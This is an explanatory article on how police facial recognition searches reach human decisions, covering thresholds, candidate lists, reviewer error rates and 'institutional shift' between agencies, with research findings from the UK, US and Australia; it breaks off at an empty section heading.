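# Institutional shift in facial recognition: how different human readings of the same output produce errors across agencies

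## How a facial recognition search reaches a human decision

Two police agencies can run the same facial recognition software on the same picture and treat the person whose name comes back differently. Researchers call this kind of difference between organisations institutional shift. It can arise because the software only compares photographs and produces numbers, so identifying someone also depends on the people who choose the photographs and interpret the numbers.

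Facial recognition is the automated comparison of faces in images. Current systems use a neural network to turn each face into a template, a set of numbers that represents its features. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* outlines how developers train such a network by feeding it pairs of images and adjusting its parameters so that two pictures of one person get a high similarity score and pictures of two different people get a low one. The trained network can then score faces it was not trained on. Somebody has to set the threshold, the lowest score that counts as a match.

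American police have used facial recognition since 2001, when the sheriff's office of Pinellas County, Florida, set up the first police system. By 2016, more than 240 agencies were searching that system about 8,000 times a month, according to *What Defense Counsel Should Know About Facial Recognition Technology* (Garvie, 2023).

### One-to-one and one-to-many

Verification checks whether two images show the same person. A passport gate does this when it compares a traveller's face with their passport photo. Identification compares a probe, the image of an unknown person, with a gallery of known faces, such as mugshots, driving licence photos or pictures from the internet.

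An identification search often amounts to a very large number of verifications, each of which adds to the risk of error. Suppose an algorithm wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a million. That rate is negligible at a passport gate, but searching a gallery of 180,000 faces at the same threshold creates 180,000 chances of a wrong match. If those chances were independent, the probability of at least one wrong match would be 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^180,000, or about 16%. Identification therefore needs a higher threshold than verification to give the same protection against false positives.

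Most police searches are retrospective, which means an officer takes a picture from an investigation and searches a database for the person after the event. A live system instead checks each face that passes a camera against a watchlist and alerts staff, who must decide on the spot whether to approach someone. It needs a similarity threshold because every passer-by has a closest match on the watchlist, and without a threshold each one would trigger an alert. A third type of search falls between these two, with an officer using a phone to search for a match to a photograph of someone who is present.

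The error rate reported for a live system depends on what the false alerts are divided by. *Human oversight of Facial Recognition Technology in forensic applications*, which White, Towler and colleagues submitted as evidence to the UK Parliament in 2021, compares two published figures for the London police's live system. The police divided the false alerts by everyone the cameras had scanned and got 0.1%. Researchers at the University of Essex divided by the faces the software had flagged and got 80%. Both can be true. If 20,000 people walk past and the system raises 25 alerts, 20 of them wrong, the false alerts equal 0.1% of the crowd and 80% of all alerts. An officer who has just received an alert needs the second figure, because it measures how often alerts are wrong.

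### From the picture to the search

A retrospective search begins when someone chooses a probe image. CCTV footage or a social media account may offer many pictures of the same person to choose from. Blur, bad exposure, an oblique angle or a hat leaves less information for both the algorithm and the person who checks the result. Garvie found no minimum standard of photo quality that applied across the United States. Some jurisdictions let officers search with forensic sketches, and the New York Police Department (NYPD) has submitted photographs of celebrities who were thought to resemble suspects instead of photographs of the suspects themselves. Other agencies check the probe first. Under the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's *Investigative Searches* policy, trained reviewers judge whether the probe is fit to search before it is used.

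Many systems then let the user edit the probe. The edit may be only a crop, but Garvie lists investigations in which officers pasted another person's eyes over a suspect's closed ones, replaced an open mouth and chin with the lower half of a face from the internet, or merged poor images of two people. The algorithm computes a template from the composite as it would from an untouched photograph, so a high score may reflect the edit more than the suspect's face.

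An officer may also choose which gallery to search. A larger gallery is more likely to contain the wanted person, but it also contains more people who look like them. Many algorithms lose accuracy when the probe and gallery photos were taken six or more years apart, according to an expert affidavit in a collection from the US National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL, 2019). When gallery photos come from the internet, even a correct match may lead to a wrong name if the photo came from a fake account.

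An agency's choice of software can also affect which candidates a search returns. The affidavit notes that departments running several algorithms on one probe have reported different candidates from each. Agencies that use the same product can still differ in how they set it up.

### Thresholds and candidate lists

The software scores the probe against every face in the gallery and ranks the results by score. It then returns the top-ranked faces, called the candidate list, to the reviewer, who judges whether a match is right. One setting limits how many faces the list can include, and another sets the minimum score for inclusion.

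The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) shows the effect of the threshold most clearly. The laboratory tested the algorithm used in the UK's Police National Database by running 3,513 searches for people who were in a gallery of about 180,000 images and 3,914 for people who were not.

| Threshold | Person in the gallery: search returns them | Person not in the gallery: search returns somebody |
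|---|---|---|
| None | 99.97% | 100% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% |

In the first row, with no threshold, the algorithm ranked the right face first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches where the person was in the gallery. When the person was absent, it still returned a list every time, and every candidate on those lists was wrong. This is normal behavior, because the software sorts the gallery by likeness and some face always ranks first, however poor the likeness.

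An agency might search without a threshold because its probe images may be poorer than the laboratory's, which were mostly good photographs of cooperative volunteers. A poor image lowers the right person's score too, and a strict threshold would remove that person from the list. NIST (2019), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, found that for at least 5% of images the right face often came first but scored too low to separate true matches from false ones, so a human had to decide. NIST called a search with the threshold at zero "investigation" and a search with any higher threshold "identification".

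Without a threshold, only the length of the list limits how many strangers a reviewer sees. According to the affidavit, NYPD lists contain 200 or more candidates. The affidavit also cites documents from one police department showing that officers investigated and eventually charged the person ranked 319th. That does not prove the charge was mistaken, but someone had to pass over 318 candidates whom the algorithm had scored as more similar to the probe.

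### What a score of 93 means

Agencies' presets also determine whether the reviewer sees the similarity score, and in what form. The affidavit describes scores shown as percentages, whole numbers out of an unknown total, decimals and star ratings. Percentages are the most misleading, because a score of 93% indicates how similar two images are on one vendor's scale, not the probability that they show the same person.

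The score scales are arbitrary. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025) tested another vendor's product on the same image set and found no errors of either kind at thresholds from 3052 to 3981. Nobody would read a score of 3500 as a probability, and a 93 looks like one only because the scale it comes from stops at 100.

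Even if all vendors used the same scale, a similarity score could not show how likely a match is to be right. That likelihood depends on how often the wanted person is in the gallery, which cannot be learned by comparing two faces. If the person is in the gallery in 500 of 1,000 searches at the table's 0.80 threshold, about 495 searches return the right face and about 14 return only strangers, so roughly 97% of the searches that return anyone include the right person. If the person is in the gallery in only 20 of the 1,000, about 20 searches return the right face and 26 return only strangers, and the figure drops to about 43% with the same software and threshold. An agency that searches local mugshots for repeat shoplifters and one that searches the same gallery for passing tourists could be in these two positions without knowing it.

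### Review and follow-up

The reviewer compares the probe with the candidates and decides whether any of them is the same person. The reviewer can conclude that none of them is, which will often be correct when the search has no threshold. The comparison is difficult because the algorithm has already filtered out the people who look obviously different. The screen may also show each candidate's arrest record, so a reviewer can match the crime to the record instead of comparing the faces. When Garvie wrote, most US jurisdictions did not require reviewers to be trained or certified, or to record how they had reached a conclusion. The UK's Home Office describes a more formal arrangement for its new national service, in which specially trained operators, not the algorithm, make the decisions based on its suggestions, and an investigating officer takes over if there is a match.

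Most agencies treat the reviewer's choice as an investigative lead, a result that may direct an inquiry but does not establish identity. Michigan State Police print on their reports that the result "is an investigative lead only and is not probable cause to arrest". An officer must then look for corroboration, meaning evidence against the person that does not depend on the face match, and decide how much is enough before the lead can contribute to an arrest. That amount should depend on how reliable the lead is. Garvie objects that nobody knew this, because researchers had tested algorithms and people separately, but as of 2023 no study had comprehensively evaluated the two together as police use them.

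### Errors by the algorithm and errors by the reviewer

An algorithm false positive occurs when images of two different people produce a similarity score above the threshold. Where there is no threshold, the National Physical Laboratory counts any candidate returned for a person who is not in the gallery as a false positive. An algorithm false negative occurs when the wanted person is in the gallery but scores below the threshold or ranks too low to appear on the candidate list. A reviewer makes a false positive by picking the wrong person from the list and a false negative by rejecting the right one.

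A reviewer can reject a wrong candidate but cannot recover a person the software left off the list. Agencies that worry about missing someone therefore have a reason to lower the threshold and lengthen the list. Both changes make avoiding false positives depend more on the reviewer and less on the software.

Reviewers' performance depends on two separate things, sensitivity and criterion. Sensitivity is how well a reviewer tells whether two faces belong to the same person, and criterion is how readily they say "same" when in doubt. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition ...* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) measured both in 801 untrained volunteers, who looked at pairs of faces that commercial algorithms had scored as similar. The volunteers accepted 67% of the true pairs and 21% of the highest-scoring false pairs.

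A hypothetical reviewer, A, works at that level. Given 100 true pairs and 100 false ones, A says "same" to 67 of the true pairs and 21 of the false. A colleague, B, says "same" to 79 and 33, accepting twelve more pairs of each kind. The standard measure of sensitivity is d′ = z(true pairs accepted) − z(false pairs accepted), where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Both reviewers have a d′ of about 1.25, so they are equally good at telling faces apart. The criterion, c, is the average of the same two z values with the sign reversed. It is +0.18 for A, a slight reluctance to say "same", and −0.18 for B, a slight readiness to say it.

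A test of face-matching skill that measured only sensitivity would not distinguish A from B. Two agencies could recruit equally able reviewers, give them the same software, and still name different numbers of innocent people if one agency's habits or instructions made its staff more willing to say "same". The difference would matter more on a long candidate list than in this example, because false pairs far outnumber true ones on a long list.

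## What institutional shift means

The term institutional shift comes from a white paper that Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) published in November 2020. The institute had held a workshop that May on how well facial recognition works outside the settings where developers test it. Fei-Fei Li, one of the organisers, recalled in Stanford HAI's *Developing Better, Less-Biased Facial Recognition Technology* (2020) that they had the idea for the workshop while Clearview AI, which sells face searches to police, was making headlines with claims of high accuracy.

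Several vendors were reporting accuracies above 99% on standard tests. *Evaluating Facial Recognition Technology* (Ho, Black and colleagues, 2020) gave two reasons why a customer might not get the same results. The customer's images may differ from those the vendor used to train and test the algorithm, which is called domain shift. The customer's staff may also interpret or use the output in their own way, which is called institutional shift. The paper defines institutional shift as "differences in the human interpretation and usage of models across institutions", and adds that it can occur even when the data are identical.

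Requiring identical data works like a control in an experiment. When two agencies search different pictures, nobody can tell how much of the gap between their conclusions comes from the pictures and how much from the way each agency interprets its results. If the pictures are the same, any gap must come from the people, the rules they follow or the settings they choose.

### The contrast with domain shift

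Domain shift happens because a neural network learns patterns from one type of image, and those patterns may not hold in another. Ho and colleagues point to evidence that developers commonly train on photographs from websites such as Flickr. The people in them mostly knew they were being photographed, so the faces tend to be clear and well lit. Labeled Faces in the Wild, a common test set, has similar limits. It contains few images with poor lighting, extreme poses or low resolution, though a still from a camera above a shop door may have all three. Partly for this reason, its creators warned that no score on it shows an algorithm to be fit for commercial use.

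A little notation makes the contrast exact. Let *x* stand for the images in a search and *y* for the truth about whether two faces belong to the same person. Groh (2022), in *Identifying the Context Shift between Test Benchmarks and Production Data*, gives the standard definition of a distribution shift, the broader machine-learning term for such differences in data:

P₁(x, y) ≠ P₂(x, y)

This means that the mix of images and true answers differs between two sets of data, such as a vendor's test set and a police force's casework. Now let *s* be the similarity score and *d* an agency's decision to accept or reject a match. Ho and colleagues give no formula for institutional shift, but between agencies A and B its pure form would be:

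P_A(x, y) = P_B(x, y), but P_A(d | x, s) ≠ P_B(d | x, s)

Both agencies search the same kinds of pictures and get the same scores from the same algorithm. But for a given picture and score, one agency is more likely than the other to accept the match.

In the white paper's example, two police departments in adjacent jurisdictions run identical systems on identical images but could still "exhibit sharply different operational performance". In *How regulators can get facial recognition technology right*, a Brookings commentary by the same four authors, the departments reach different conclusions about a suspect because one requires a higher threshold than its neighbour.

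The term is also used for a second comparison, between an agency and the vendor's laboratory, where specialists run the software and nobody acts on the results. An agency can differ from the laboratory without differing from other agencies. If every police force over-trusted its software to the same degree, all of them would fall short of the vendor's figures, with no institutional shift between them.

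### Three ways of misusing the output

Ho and colleagues list three ways people can go wrong when making decisions with an algorithm's advice. People may over-trust the output, giving it more weight than its reliability warrants. They may ignore it because they do not understand it, do not trust it or consider themselves better qualified. This is usually called algorithm aversion when it gives the output less weight than it deserves. Or they may credit the output selectively, accepting what fits their existing beliefs and discounting the rest.

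Most of the evidence the paper cites for these failures concerns other tools. For ignoring output, it cites research on judges who receive risk scores, which are algorithmic estimates of how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss a court date. For over-trust, it cites an experiment in which people trusted a system that gave random answers but was billed by its makers as accurate, and another on how irrelevant numbers influence legal experts' sentencing decisions. For selective crediting, it again cites research on judges, some of whom appear to have treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants when both had moderate risk scores. On facial recognition itself, it cites Garvie's work and a news report to show that some police trust matches regardless of the system's accuracy or the confidence level it assigns to the result.

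Findings about judges may not fully carry over to police reviewers. A judge cannot check a risk score on the spot because it predicts the future, whereas a reviewer has two photographs to compare. Comparing them might protect the reviewer from a bad suggestion, or it might give them false confidence in a resemblance that the algorithm found. Also, even conclusive proof that people misuse algorithmic advice would not establish that one organisation misuses it more than another.

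### Four agencies and 1,000 identical searches

A hypothetical example shows how much the results could depend on the agency. Four agencies run the same 1,000 searches with the same software, and each considers only the top candidate. That candidate is the right person in 600 searches and a lookalike in the other 400.

Agency A over-trusts the software and accepts every top candidate. Agency B's reviewers compare the faces and accept 67% of the true matches and 21% of the lookalikes. Agency C distrusts the software and ignores all its output. Agency D looks at the candidate's history, accepting 90% of candidates with a criminal record and 10% of the rest. Half of the candidates have a record, among both the true matches and the lookalikes. (The gallery would have to include people without records, as a collection of driving licence photographs does.)

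| Agency | Right leads | Wrong leads | Share of leads that are wrong | True matches lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: accepts everything | 600 | 400 | 40% | 0 |
| B: compares the faces | 402 | 84 | 17% | 198 |
| C: ignores everything | 0 | 0 | no leads | 600 |
| D: goes by criminal record | 300 | 200 | 40% | 300 |

B's rates come from the experiment by Edakoth and colleagues, in which volunteers judged pairs of high-quality images. All the other numbers are invented. The table is therefore not a forecast for any real agency.

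The software would get the same benchmark score in all four cases, because it ranked the right face first in 60% of the searches. But the number of innocent people under investigation would range from none to 400. Agency C protects innocent people best but gets nothing from its software. Choosing between A and B means deciding whether avoiding 316 wrong leads is worth losing 198 right ones, which nobody can determine from an accuracy test.

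Agency D's errors fall mostly on people with criminal records, which its total does not show. Of its 200 wrong leads, 180 concern people with records and 20 concern people without, so an innocent lookalike is nine times as likely to be investigated if they have a record. In this example, having a record is unrelated to whether two faces match, and D's reviewers accept true matches and lookalikes at the same rate of 50%. They may feel that they are exercising judgement because they reject half of what the software gives them, but tossing a coin would produce just as many right and wrong leads and would spread the wrong ones evenly between the two groups.

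### Hard cases at the boundary

Real differences between agencies rarely fit neatly into institutional shift or domain shift. A useful check is to imagine two agencies swapping images while keeping their own staff, settings and rules. A difference in results that stays with the agency is institutional shift, and one that moves with the images is domain shift.

When two agencies apply different thresholds to the same images, the difference counts as pure institutional shift under this check. A higher threshold removes faces from the candidate list, so the agencies' reviewers see different lists, but the similarity scores are the same. Choosing a threshold is a way of interpreting those scores, even if someone chose it years before the review.

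The choice of threshold can greatly affect both bias and the number of leads. Police chiefs in the UK learned in September 2024 that the software for their national database returned wrong candidates more often for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. According to documents obtained by Wilding and Boffey (*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*), the share of searches with a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the change the following month.

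UK forces run about 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). At that volume, the higher threshold would cut the number of searches with a possible match from 14,000 to 3,500. It is unknown how many of the other 10,500 would have included the right person. This was a before-and-after comparison on one national system, so it shows the effect a threshold can have but not how two agencies differ.

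The threshold can influence who is affected by errors, as well as how many errors there are. ID Tech Wire, a trade publication, reported on the National Physical Laboratory's tests of NeoFace, an algorithm that police in London and South Wales have used. At thresholds of 0.58 and below, Black people were significantly more likely than white or Asian people to trigger a false positive. This difference disappeared at higher thresholds. Two police forces using the same product could therefore have quite different problems with racial bias if one set its threshold above 0.58 and the other did not.

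Suppose one agency exports the original frame from a CCTV recording, while an officer at another photographs the monitor with a phone and submits that picture. This case involves both kinds of shift. The officer's shortcut is a difference in how an institution uses the system, but it affects the result by changing the data, which is domain shift. The phone picture may add glare and blur, so the algorithm may return different candidates. This fits Groh's view that distribution shifts are only symptoms of changes in how people create, collect and curate data.

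The reviewer may also be less accurate if they compare the candidates with the phone picture instead of the recording. Little research is available to estimate either effect. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025) notes that most accuracy tests have used high-quality images, and *Peepers & Pixels* (2025) notes that few studies have systematically examined how low resolution affects human recognition. An agency could separate the two causes by running the exported frame and the phone picture through the same software and giving both sets of results to the same reviewers. Any difference would come from the image. If agencies still disagreed about the exported frame, the image could not be the reason.

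Differences between galleries also involve both the institution and the data, although the data account for most of the effect. An agency that searches its own mugshots will get different candidates for the same probe than one that searches billions of internet photographs, no matter how similar their reviewers are. Choosing the gallery is an institutional decision, but a difference in results does not show that either agency's reviewers are more careful.

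Two agencies can share a gallery and still have different data. In the earlier comparison, the repeat shoplifters were far more likely to be in the gallery than the passing tourists. Machine-learning researchers use the term "prior probability shift" for a change in how common each true answer is. An agency may produce more wrong leads because it is searching for people who are not in the gallery, but this is easy to mistake for institutional shift because the agency looks careless.

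Institutional shift is clearest when agencies differ only in whether they require corroboration. Suppose two agencies run identical searches and their reviewers pick the same candidates, but one arrests people based on the match alone and the other first requires independent evidence. If both start with agency B's 84 wrong leads, and the evidence check stops a hypothetical 90% of them, the first agency makes 84 wrong arrests and the second makes about 8. A study that measured only how well reviewers identify faces would find no difference between the agencies. The UK's written policy is similar to the second agency's. The Home Office describes results from the national database as intelligence, not evidence, and requires investigators to seek corroboration before they act.

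### Whether the differences are large

Ho and colleagues do not number the steps of their argument, but it comes down to these four:

1. The result of a search depends on the algorithm and on the people who use its output.
2. Institutions use that output differently.
3. The differences are large enough to change results substantially.
4. Therefore, an algorithm's accuracy on a benchmark does not settle how accurate an agency's identifications will be.

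Results depend on people wherever a person reviews the matches. The 2021 version of *Evaluating Facial Recognition Technology*, in the *Denver Law Review*, cites a NIST report stating that nearly all uses of the technology need some human review and that human reviewers make errors. Results depend on people even at an unstaffed gate, because someone has to choose the threshold.

There is also good evidence that institutions use the output differently. The white paper mentions a US sheriff's office that used no threshold, although the vendor recommended 99% for police work. Agencies also vary in how often they search. According to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner, London's Metropolitan Police ran 31,078 face searches on the UK's national database in 2023–24, compared with 5,290 by Greater Manchester, 3,813 by Scotland and 1,727 by South Wales. However, these forces differ greatly in size,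 and search counts are weak evidence of how officers interpret the results.

The claim that the differences are large has the weakest support. One could test it by giving several agencies the same probes, gallery and software, letting each follow its usual procedures, and comparing their results with the correct answers. No published study appears to have done this. Proficiency tests for forensic face examiners may come closer, but they usually test the comparison of faces rather than an agency's whole process, from choosing a probe to deciding on an arrest.

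The white paper contains no measurements. It cites no source for its statement about the two adjacent departments, and the 2021 version adds only a reference to a 2009 survey of policy and implementation issues, which predates today's neural networks. The paper recommends experiments within agencies but acknowledges that these could not easily capture factors such as management and budget, which vary only between institutions.

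*'Assisted' Facial Recognition and the Reinvention of Suspicion and Discretion in Digital Policing* (Fussey, Davies and Innes, 2020) provides the closest real comparison. It combines two separate evaluations of live facial recognition, one in London and one in South Wales. Researchers sat in the surveillance vans and watched officers respond to alerts, for more than 50 hours in London and 35 in South Wales. Both forces used NEC algorithms. London kept NEC's recommended threshold of 0.55, while South Wales eventually raised its threshold to 0.59.

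Across the published results, London officers judged 27 of 43 alerts credible (63%), while South Wales officers judged 158 of 2,900 credible (about 5%). Most of the South Wales alerts came from a single event, the 2017 Champions League final, for which the force had loaded many poor-quality images. Without that event, South Wales officers judged 80 of 268 alerts credible (30%), still less than half the London rate.

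The gap may reflect something other than institutional shift, because the forces had different watchlists, cameras and locations, and South Wales upgraded its algorithm partway through the trial. If a larger share of the South Wales alerts were plainly wrong, equally careful officers would have rejected more of them. The South Wales rate also varied from 0% to 100% between events, although some events produced only a handful of alerts. In London, checks in the street confirmed 9 of the 43 alerts as correct, so officers had accepted many that nobody could confirm. The published South Wales results include no equivalent figure, so it is impossible to say which force's officers judged better. Fussey and colleagues show in detail that the two forces organised their operations differently and that these choices affected the results, but their data cannot isolate how much of the gap came from the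 officers' judgement.

The UK's national database would be a good place to run the missing test. Every force already searches the same gallery with the same algorithm, so researchers would only need to give several forces the same probes. In December 2025 the Home Office said it had asked the police inspectorate to carry out an inspection, with support from the Forensic Science Regulator, and expected it to begin by the end of March 2026. Such an inspection could compare the forces' procedures, but it would measure institutional shift only if it also compared their decisions on identical searches.

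Changing the threshold can greatly change what the same system returns, as the fall from 56% to 14% suggests. But nobody has measured how much agencies differ in reading the same candidate list. This gap weakens the white paper's claim of "sharply different" performance, though its conclusion does not depend on that claim. A benchmark could stand in for an agency's accuracy only if the human differences had been shown to be small, and nobody has shown this.

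The four-agency example suggests that differences between agencies' reviewers would still matter a great deal with a much better algorithm. Suppose the top candidate is right in 990 of the 1,000 searches instead of 600. Agency A, which accepts every candidate, now produces only 10 wrong leads. Agency B, with the same acceptance rates as before, produces about 2 but rejects 327 true matches. Over-trust now does much less harm than it did with the weaker algorithm, while unnecessary rejection does much more.

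Police searches also probably don't reach 990 in 1,000, since even a near-perfect algorithm cannot return someone who is not in the gallery.

### Measuring accuracy or banning police use

Ho and colleagues deliberately limit their subject to testing. They list privacy, consent, transparency and biased use as serious concerns but set them aside because people can agree more easily on how to test a system than on what values should govern it. Testing was also an urgent practical question because nearly every bill on facial recognition at the time called for some proof of accuracy. One federal proposal required independent tests under typical operating conditions before police could get a warrant to use the technology. Few of the bills explained how to carry out such tests.

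The authors also argue that accuracy matters to the ethical debate. If a system performs badly, or much worse for some groups, that may be enough to rule it out without settling deeper disagreements. Ho told Stanford HAI that, on one view, accuracy alone might disqualify a range of current uses. If a system performs well, worries about misidentification shrink, but worries about surveillance and free expression grow. The authors were not defending police use as it stood and considered a pause for further study prudent.

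Some people who saw a draft thought this approach was mistaken, and the white paper ends with a page that sets out their objection without naming them. The page opens with Robert Williams, a Black man from the Detroit area whom police arrested in front of his wife and children in January 2020 after a wrong match. The objection is that the human cost of the technology, which falls most heavily on vulnerable communities, should come first. The page calls operational performance a "side show" to the question of when to ban harmful technology, and says that police use "should be categorically banned". The contents page of the 2021 law review version lists no dissent.

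The dissenters disagree with the authors about whether any test result could make police use acceptable, not about whether institutions use the same output differently. If no result could, measuring institutional shift has no bearing on the decision, and years of testing might even delay a ban. Otherwise, someone has to measure it, with tests that include the officers as well as the software.

Each side's argument gives the other some support. The authors concede that greater accuracy makes surveillance more worrying, so part of the dissenters' case would stand even if the system were perfectly accurate. The dissenters rely on a wrongful arrest and on unequal error rates, which are both failures of performance. An argument for a ban that did not depend on accuracy would have to hold even for a system that never picked the wrong person, used by officers who never misread its output.

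## How well people detect a wrong match

A common assurance about facial recognition is that a human checks every match. The protection this gives depends on how often the reviewer notices a mistake. Reviewers usually know what the software has suggested, which can sway them. To measure how well people compare faces without that influence, researchers withhold the software's answer.

### Why strangers' faces are hard to compare

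Most people can recognise a friend in a blurred old photograph because they have seen that face in many lights and moods. Someone comparing two photographs of strangers has no such experience. A difference between the photographs could be due to the camera, ageing, or a different person.

People tend to underestimate how hard it is to match unfamiliar faces. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching*, note that participants in experiments are often surprised by the difficulty. They suspect that even people who compare faces for a living may be unaware of it, because recognising familiar faces is so easy and because they rarely find out whether a decision was right.

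The average observer gets 10–30% of these judgements wrong, depending on the test, according to *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (2024). Individual scores vary far more. On the Glasgow Face Matching Test, which asks whether two photographs show the same person, they have ranged from 53%, barely better than guessing, to 100%. *Use-inspired basic research on individual differences in face identification* (Lander, Bruce and Bindemann, 2018) cites studies in which IQ explained only 3–4% of the variation in this ability. An intelligent, careful officer can therefore be bad at comparing faces without knowing it.

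Reviewers also rarely see strangers who look obviously different, because the software has already filtered them out. The remaining pairs are a particular problem, as Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) explain in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*. An algorithm may miss a true match because of a face mask, an injury or a poor picture, and a person at a passport gate can see the mask and allow for it. But when a good algorithm wrongly matches two people, they probably share the features that humans notice too, so the reviewer can make the same mistake.

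### Testing people on the errors of current software

The 2026 experiment by Edakoth and colleagues tested how well untrained people catch these errors. The researchers started with 2,290 passport-style photographs of 2,087 people and four commercial algorithms of similar accuracy. The algorithms score on different scales, so the researchers made them comparable using the false match rate, the share of pairs of strangers that score above a threshold. For each algorithm, they found the thresholds that gave false match rates of one in 1,000, one in 10,000, one in 100,000 and one in a million.

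These four thresholds define three score bands. The researchers took each algorithm's three highest-scoring pairs of strangers from each band, excluding twins. For each algorithm, they also added the three lowest-scoring pairs of the same person that still cleared the strictest threshold.

Each of the 801 volunteers judged the twelve pairs from one algorithm in random order. They rated each pair on a seven-point scale, from "absolutely certain" that the people were different to "absolutely certain" that they were the same. They had no time limit, and most finished within ten minutes. The researchers counted "I am not sure" as "different".

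The volunteers' 21% false positive rate comes from the strictest band alone. They wrongly accepted 8.5% of the false pairs in the most permissive band and about 10% in the middle band, a rate calculated from the published sensitivity and criterion. Edakoth and colleagues write that detection dropped by more than half at the highest setting, but by their own figures it fell from 91.5% to 79%, while missed errors more than doubled.

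Sensitivity (d′) fell from 1.81 in the most permissive band to 1.24 in the strictest, and the criterion fell from 0.46 to 0.18. The researchers interpret the lower criterion as a weaker tendency to answer "different", but the pairs in the strictest band probably just looked more alike. The volunteers did not know which band a pair came from, and the calculation used the same true pairs for all three bands. Any rise in false positives would therefore lower both numbers, even if the volunteers had never changed how readily they said "same".

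The volunteers also made errors that the algorithms had not. Because of how the researchers chose the pairs, every true pair had a higher similarity score than any false one. A threshold set at one in a million would have sorted all twelve pairs correctly, but the volunteers rejected a third of the true ones.

### Fewer errors, but harder ones

A stricter threshold removes the weaker resemblances first, so the errors that get past it involve the closest lookalikes. Suppose software compares a million pairs of strangers. At a false match rate of one in 1,000, it sends 1,000 wrong matches to a reviewer. About 900 of them fall in the most permissive band and 90 in the middle one, and the last 10 score higher still. Applying the volunteers' error rates to each band gives these results:

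| False match rate at the threshold | Wrong matches sent to review | Wrong matches the reviewer accepts | Share the reviewer removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 88 | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 11 | 89% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 2 | 79% |

The study did not test the one pair in a million above the top band, and the table is calculated as if people do no worse on those pairs. The table probably overstates how many wrong matches people miss, because the volunteers saw the highest-scoring false pairs from each band.

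Edakoth and colleagues found that reviewers remove a smaller share of the errors when the software's threshold is stricter, but the number of errors that get past both the software and the reviewer falls from 88 to 2. An agency that relaxed its threshold to make its reviewers' work easier would therefore accept far more wrong matches. The researchers warn that stricter settings increase the risks where agencies rely on human oversight, but the practical danger is that an agency will tighten its threshold and still assume that its reviewers catch nine errors in ten.

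### Why equally accurate algorithms gave different results

The volunteers' results also depended on which algorithm supplied the pairs. In the strictest band, the published sensitivity and criterion imply that people wrongly accepted about 17% of the false pairs from algorithms A and D, 24% from B and 29% from C. The four algorithms had similar error rates of their own, so a buyer comparing them on a benchmark would have seen little reason to prefer A to C.

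Edakoth and colleagues suggest that some algorithms rely more than others on the features people use to compare faces. If an algorithm judges likeness much as a human does, its mistakes will look convincing to a human. If it relies on something people hardly notice, it may match two faces that a reviewer can easily tell apart. On this view, an agency should prefer software whose errors are obvious to reviewers.

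The study did not test that explanation, and it provides only weak evidence that the algorithms differ beyond the pairs tested. Each algorithm contributed just three false pairs to each band. About 200 people judged each set, enough to show that algorithm C's three pairs were harder than A's. Another three pairs from C might not be harder, since one pair of unusually similar faces could account for much of the gap.

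The study also used only frontal, evenly lit photographs, whereas police probes are often angled or unevenly lit. The volunteers judged one pair at a time, as staff at a passport gate do, and never saw a candidate list. Even a low error rate per pair could add up over a list. If a reviewer had an independent 8.5% chance of accepting each of eight strangers, the chance of accepting at least one would be 1 − 0.915^8, or about 51%. Real judgements are not independent, because a reviewer can compare the candidates with one another, so finding the actual rate would require an experiment.

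### The passport studies

Researchers in Australia had run such an experiment a decade earlier, after testing passport officers on simpler comparisons. In the 2014 study, White and colleagues had students present identity cards to 30 officers at the Sydney Passport Office. Each card called up a photograph of either the student presenting it or another student. The officers rejected 6% of the genuine photographs and accepted 14% of the false ones. This was an easy version of the job because the genuine photographs were only days old and the researchers had only 17 students of the same sex from which to pick each impostor.

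A later test with pairs of photographs found no significant overall difference between passport officers and students, although the officers took much longer. On the Glasgow test, the officers averaged 79.2% and the general population 81.3%, which was also not a significant difference. All but three of the officers had taken a short course on comparing faces part by part. They had been in the job for more than eight years on average, but length of service did not predict accuracy in any of the tests.

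White, Dunn and colleagues then published the first test of people on candidate lists from a working system, in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015). The passport office's software searched more than a million passport photographs for each applicant and returned the eight most similar faces. On half of the lists, the researchers replaced one of the eight with an older photograph of the applicant, taken almost ten years earlier on average for adults. Participants had to pick out the applicant or say that nobody on the list matched.

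In the first experiment, 36 students answered correctly on 45% of the lists for adults and 39% of those for children. Someone who answered "nobody" every time would have scored 50%, but would never have caught a fraud. The second experiment allowed 18 seconds per list and compared 24 passport officers, who used the software in their daily work, with 48 students and members of the public. The officers got 48.1% right and the untrained group got 47.6%. Seven specialist examiners from the same office got 69.1%.

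The old photographs explain only some of these errors, because people also did badly on lists that did not include the applicant. In an earlier experiment, researchers put together line-ups of ten faces by hand, and people made errors about 30% of the time. White and colleagues concluded that software searching a million faces finds better lookalikes than a person can find in a small collection. This fits the unexpected result that participants were more accurate with non-Caucasian applicants (52.3%) than with Caucasian ones (48.1%). About three-quarters of Australian passport holders are Caucasian, so the software may have had many more chances to find a close double for a Caucasian applicant.

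White and colleagues estimated that the accuracy of such a system in use would be about half its benchmark score. That estimate applies to their test conditions, including that half the lists contained the applicant, and to software that is now more than ten years old. Current algorithms rank the right face first far more often. There is less reason to think reviewers have improved, and Edakoth and colleagues cite research suggesting that newer algorithms can make the reviewers' job harder.

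### What specialists achieve

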